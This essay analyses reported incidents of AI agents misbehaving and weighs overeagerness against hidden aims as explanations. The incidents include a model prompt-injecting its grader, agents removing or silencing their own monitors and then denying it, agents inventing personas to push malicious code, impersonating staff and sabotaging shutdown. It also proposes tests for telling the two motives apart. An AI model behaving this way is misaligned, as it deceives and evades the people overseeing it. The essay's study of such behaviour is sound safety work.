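The case most like the shop's comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given an earlier version of the model a coding task, and the model knew that another model would accept or reject its work. This judge rejected the work several times, partly for good reasons and partly because of an error in the software running the task. The coding model then tried a simple prompt injection on the judge, and in its reasoning described this as a prompt injection.

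The software error may have mattered a lot. The model had seen several attempts fail, and if some of the rejections were unfair, better code might not have been enough to get the work accepted.

Anthropic found fewer than ten such instances during early internal use and none in the final version of Mythos Preview. It considered the circumstances unusual and thought this injection very unlikely to fool most models. The Wharton grading tests support that judgement, since leading models mostly ignored crude instructions hidden in papers. But those models almost never reported the instructions, and Anthropic learned of its own model's attempts from a separate system that reads transcripts afterwards. A team that relied only on its reviewer might therefore never learn that its agent had attempted an injection.

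A count of fewer than ten is also hard to turn into a rate without knowing how often the model faced a judge that kept rejecting its work. Nine injections would be a rate of 9% if that happened 100 times, but 0.009% if it happened 100,000 times.

### Instructions left for other AI systems

*Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a more elaborate effort. In July 2026, AISI tested how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. To measure the models' maximum capability, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On July 28, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, and AISI stopped every run within an hour.

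Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. That implies that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). These rates are less reliable than they look, because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind.

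In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

The agent also left malicious instructions where, by its own reasoning, other AI systems might read and follow them. This was an indirect prompt injection, and no one had suggested it. None of the AI systems it targeted was checking the agent's work. The attempt to get code approved is closer to the shop's situation, although the code's reviewer was a person.

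AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but thought that in several cases it was only narrowly avoided because people were alert. It also cautioned that the test conditions were unlike those in which the public uses these models, and that no one had told the agents to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also acted this way in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

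AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, and how far it believed it was in a fictional exercise. The agent's belief matters for judging motive, because lying to a character in an exercise is different from lying to a person, but it would not change the consequences for a maintainer who had approved the code.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour. Neither agent injected anything or tried to persuade a monitor. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives a detailed account.

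On October 3 a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employees' feedback from Slack, a workplace chat service, into test tasks, and told it not to post anything there. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* adds that 82 messages later, while repairing the software, the agent applied this rule to automatic alerts for OpenAI's security team. It ordered a subagent, an agent to which it had handed part of the job, to suppress them. It had at first concluded that the rule didn't cover alerts, and the subagent had warned against silencing them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

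Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was copying a feature from a reference program into a user's code. The reference program had no monitor. Another agent had told Astra never to disable monitoring, but when Astra passed the job to a subagent, it loosened this instruction to whatever was appropriate to the reference program. Both agents then took the looser wording as permission to remove the monitor. The finished code also had a new test that required monitoring to be absent, where the old test had checked that it was present. Astra did not mention the monitor when it reported that the work was done, and it denied removing the monitor when the user asked.

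The refund agent in the running example does much the same thing when it removes a check and loosens the test that would have exposed the change. Training the monitor to resist jailbreaks wouldn't have helped OpenAI, because no one tried to fool it. OpenAI says its coding tool Codex is harder to tamper with in this way because the monitoring runs where the agent can't reach it, in the service that handles requests to the model. The shop should likewise run its reviewer somewhere the agent has no permission to edit.

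OpenAI did not give either case its highest severity rating. The company said the behaviour could be an example of "benign" over-persistence, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). But it also said it had no satisfying explanation, and it had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

### False identities in a search for answers

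Later that month, Trajectory Labs tested what Google's Gemini 4 Argon would do with an impossible task. The company had also run the injection tests on Claude Code that Anthropic commissioned. Agents had to find the official answers to problems that did not exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. There were ten such problems, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*. The instructions repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up.

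TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that on October 20 about 40 agents began searching Epoch's real website for administrators' passwords and confidential test records. Epoch noticed and set up a hotline where the agents could write to its staff. In three hours, the agents made 36,411 requests to a decoy address and sent 487 messages. In some messages they claimed to be real Epoch employees, and in others engineers or reviewers who wanted the test data.

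Trajectory Labs discovered this by reading the transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the site. Some agents realised it was a copy and got back to the real one. When the testers blocked one route, an agent found another.

Agents also posed as employees to try to persuade an AI assistant to reveal protected data. Of these incidents, this was the closest to jailbreaking a model through conversation, because the agents used a false claim of authority to try to get the assistant to break its rules. TecnoAndroid describes attempts but no success. An assistant protecting data and a reviewer deciding whether to grant approval both have to doubt what another model tells them about itself.

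IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控* reports that Trajectory Labs never told the agents to hack anything or impersonate anyone. The company admitted that it had run the experiment without the consent of the organisation that the agents attacked, and that it had relied too heavily on the model's built-in safeguards. Epoch has not independently verified which models were involved. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all such tests on November 2.

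### Overeagerness and its rivals

The organisations that reported these cases mostly interpret them as overeager attempts to finish a task. Anthropic is fairly confident that Mythos Preview's worst actions were attempts to complete users' tasks by unwanted means, and that the model had no unrelated hidden goal. AISI concludes that its agent acted to solve the challenge it was given, and that deception was a by-product. But the Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI is still trying to determine whether its agents followed instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring in particular.

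Another way to read the cases is that a monitor doesn't need to account for the attacker's motive. This follows from the view that model-written attacks are the same problem as jailbreaks.

Overeagerness makes different predictions from a hidden aim:

| | Overeager agent | Agent with a hidden aim |
|---|---|---|
| Subtlety | Often crude; hides a shortcut only when admitting it would cost the agent its result | Careful from the start |
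| Persistence | Keeps trying until it finishes or someone stops it | Makes few attempts, when the odds are good |
| When no task is blocked | Does nothing unusual | Attacks if it has a good opportunity |

Someone who thinks motive is irrelevant to the monitor expects the first two rows to matter less and less. In their view, an overeager agent will be as subtle and persistent as the obstacle requires and its abilities allow, so a monitor has to be ready for the same attacks whatever the agent's motive. This view leads to no prediction about the last row, because it concerns how dangerous an attack is once a model has written it, not how often models will write one.

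#### Subtlety

The workarounds that Anthropic's monitoring found in Mythos Preview's internal use showed no attempt at subtlety, and they often failed. The prompt injection against the judge was also simple. This behavior is consistent with overeagerness.

But crude attacks are also the easiest to find. Suppose that half of all attempts are subtle, and that a monitor catches 95% of the crude ones and 5% of the subtle ones. Then 95% of the attempts it catches will be crude, and if it catches nine, there is a 63% chance that all nine will be crude. A short list of crude attempts is therefore weak evidence that no subtle ones took place.

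Some of the known cases were less clumsy. One early version of Mythos Preview came across the exact answer to an estimation question through a forbidden method, then reasoned that its final answer shouldn't be too accurate. When asked to find security flaws in software, early versions occasionally inserted flaws and reported them as if they were already there. In one training episode, the model's internal activity suggested that it was working out how to keep a grader from noticing certain actions, though its written reasoning didn't mention this. Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none by the final version, but warned that the rate might be higher where there is more to cover up.

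Each of these cases can be explained without a hidden aim, because honesty could have lost the model credit for the task. The cases do show that an agent with no aim beyond its task can still deceive the system that checks it, as the irrelevance reading predicts. AISI's agent went further by inventing supporters for its own code.

Anthropic's measurements of the model's internal activity help to rule out innocent confusion as a general explanation. While the model was doing something forbidden, this activity regularly showed patterns associated with rule-breaking and concealment, even when its written reasoning gave no clear sign of them. This is evidence that the model recognised what it was doing, but not of why it did it, since it could have knowingly broken a rule just to achieve some ordinary goal.

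#### Persistence

Mythos Preview tried its injection only after several rejections. During training it sometimes retried a failed action hundreds of times. The unsanctioned activity at AISI lasted from July 25 to July 28. A careful saboteur would be unlikely to act this way, since every failure risks exposure and tens of thousands of requests in an afternoon are bound to attract attention.

Gemini's persistence is poor evidence about motive because the instructions demanded it. In earlier tests by the security company Irregular, Gemini agents ended up attacking real companies that shared names with the fictional ones in the tests. But a Google security executive says in Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out* that the model stopped in all three instances. The models and tasks may have differed in other ways, but the order never to give up could explain much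 of the contrast.

Persistent attackers are a problem for the view that models have a harder task than people. That view depends on failure having serious consequences for the attacker, and these agents mostly carried on as though it had none. Their persistence makes them easier to catch, but the prospect of being caught won't deter them, so someone has to stop them.

The earlier formula for an attacker that may be stopped after each failure shows roughly how much the attacker's style matters. Suppose a clumsy agent has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, and each failure has a 90% chance of ending the attack. Its overall chance of success is 1.1%. A careful agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts, and whose failures end the attack only 10% of the time, has a 34% chance. So the monitor may not need to identify an agent's motive, but a developer who had tested it only against clumsy,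 overeager agents could badly underestimate the danger from a careful one.

#### When no task is blocked

Mythos Preview used most of its workarounds when it lacked access it needed or when a fault stopped it from working. In training, it occasionally got past network restrictions, and in every case Anthropic observed, it used the access only for its task. AISI's agents never tried to break out of their test environment or attack AISI's own systems, which an agent with wider ambitions might have done. This pattern is the best evidence for overeagerness, because a model with a hidden aim would have had other uses for that access.

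A simulated user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a test computer and notify the researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several public but obscure websites. Anthropic describes this as an unrequested effort to demonstrate success. If so, the model was still pursuing something close to its task, but "finishing the task" only loosely describes what overeager models do.

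GPT-6 Astra's conduct is harder to explain. The monitor doesn't seem to have been in the way of the feature Astra was copying. Astra may have removed it because it was copying the reference program too literally, and that program had no monitor. OpenAI doesn't require monitoring in evaluations of its weaker models, so a program without a monitor was not in itself strange. But copying too literally doesn't explain why Astra said it hadn't removed the monitor. Perhaps it was protecting a job it had already reported as finished, or had lost track of what its subagent had done. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called the denial a lie in a post quoted by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*.

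Astra's written reasoning may not be enough to establish its motive. The Stack quotes OpenAI as saying that the model's chains of thought often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. OpenAI therefore plans to run paired tests, restart agents repeatedly from the same point to see how they continue, and examine their internal activity. In a paired test, for example, the reference program might lack a monitor in one version and a harmless usage counter in the other. An agent that is only copying too literally should remove both equally often. Removing the monitor more often would suggest that it was specifically avoiding oversight.

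In staged tests, models have already misbehaved for reasons unrelated to a blocked task. The Claude judges that Lynch and colleagues tested could have given the correct label at any time, but many gave a false one because of the consequences of the correct one. The prompt described those consequences, so the results don't measure how often a judge would think of them unaided. But they show that overeagerness can't be the only reason a model deceives its developer, even if it explains most of the incidents found so far.

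### How common this is, and where it might come from

News reports of incidents don't reliably show how often they happen. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. More than half of them (25) combined overreach with deception, but people are more likely to report an incident if the agent lied about it.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* comes closer to giving a rate for how often coding agents weaken monitoring or review without the user's permission. Severe cases appeared in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions (about 95) in the SWE-chat collection, but in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from the research organisation Transluce. An agent with a fixed urge to escape monitoring should show it in both collections. The gap suggests that circumstances matter a great deal, though the collections may also differ in the models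 used or the kinds of work assigned.

Training is one possible source of overeagerness. In May 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a series of simple mathematics problems, warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished, and instructed them to allow it. Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* reports that OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in seven and o4-mini in one. Palisade suggested that training on mathematics and coding problems might accidentally reward models more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions.

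This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why so many of these incidents began with an obstacle. It also suggests a problem with using judges in training, because a judge that rejects a model's work is an obstacle too, and the model gets its reward if it can make the judge approve. The model that Zhao and colleagues were training learned to win approval with nearly empty answers, but showed no sign of understanding why they worked. Mythos Preview, by contrast, knew what an injection was and used one when ordinary work failed. The OpenAI agents that METR (2026) investigated even tried to fool a scorer that never checked their transcripts.

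If overeagerness is a habit learned in training, developers should be able to reduce it through training. Anthropic adjusted its training several times in response to Mythos Preview's behaviour, and found no injections on judges when it monitored the final version. That fits the hypothesis, but the circumstances that produced the injections were already rare, and training might make later attempts harder to detect.

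### What the motive changes for the shop

The shop's reviewer can do its job without knowing the agent's motive. When Claude Code's auto mode blocked an early version of Mythos Preview from starting a process with extra permissions, the model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the request and tried again. Auto mode blocked the second attempt too, which only required recognising that the action was still forbidden.

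The shop's managers have more reason to care about the agent's motive, because the best way to prevent an attack depends on what causes it. If the agent is overeager, they can give it tasks it can complete, fix a reviewer that rejects good work, and let the agent report that it is stuck without being penalized for it. AISI is now adding checks that its tasks can be solved in the intended way. These measures would do little against an agent with a hidden aim, which might behave well until it had a good chance of getting something important approved. To stop that agent, the shop would need a reviewer that can withstand a well-prepared first attempt.

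To help decide which problem they have, the managers could give copies of the agent the same programming task with three different reviewers: one that judges fairly, one that wrongly rejects everything, and one that approves so readily that sabotage would be easy. An overeager agent should try to manipulate only the reviewer that rejects everything. If an agent slipped something harmful past the careless reviewer, when honest work would have passed just as easily, its behaviour would need a different explanation. Finding no sabotage would be less conclusive, because an agent with a hidden aim might recognise the test. Anthropic's measurements suggest that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests.
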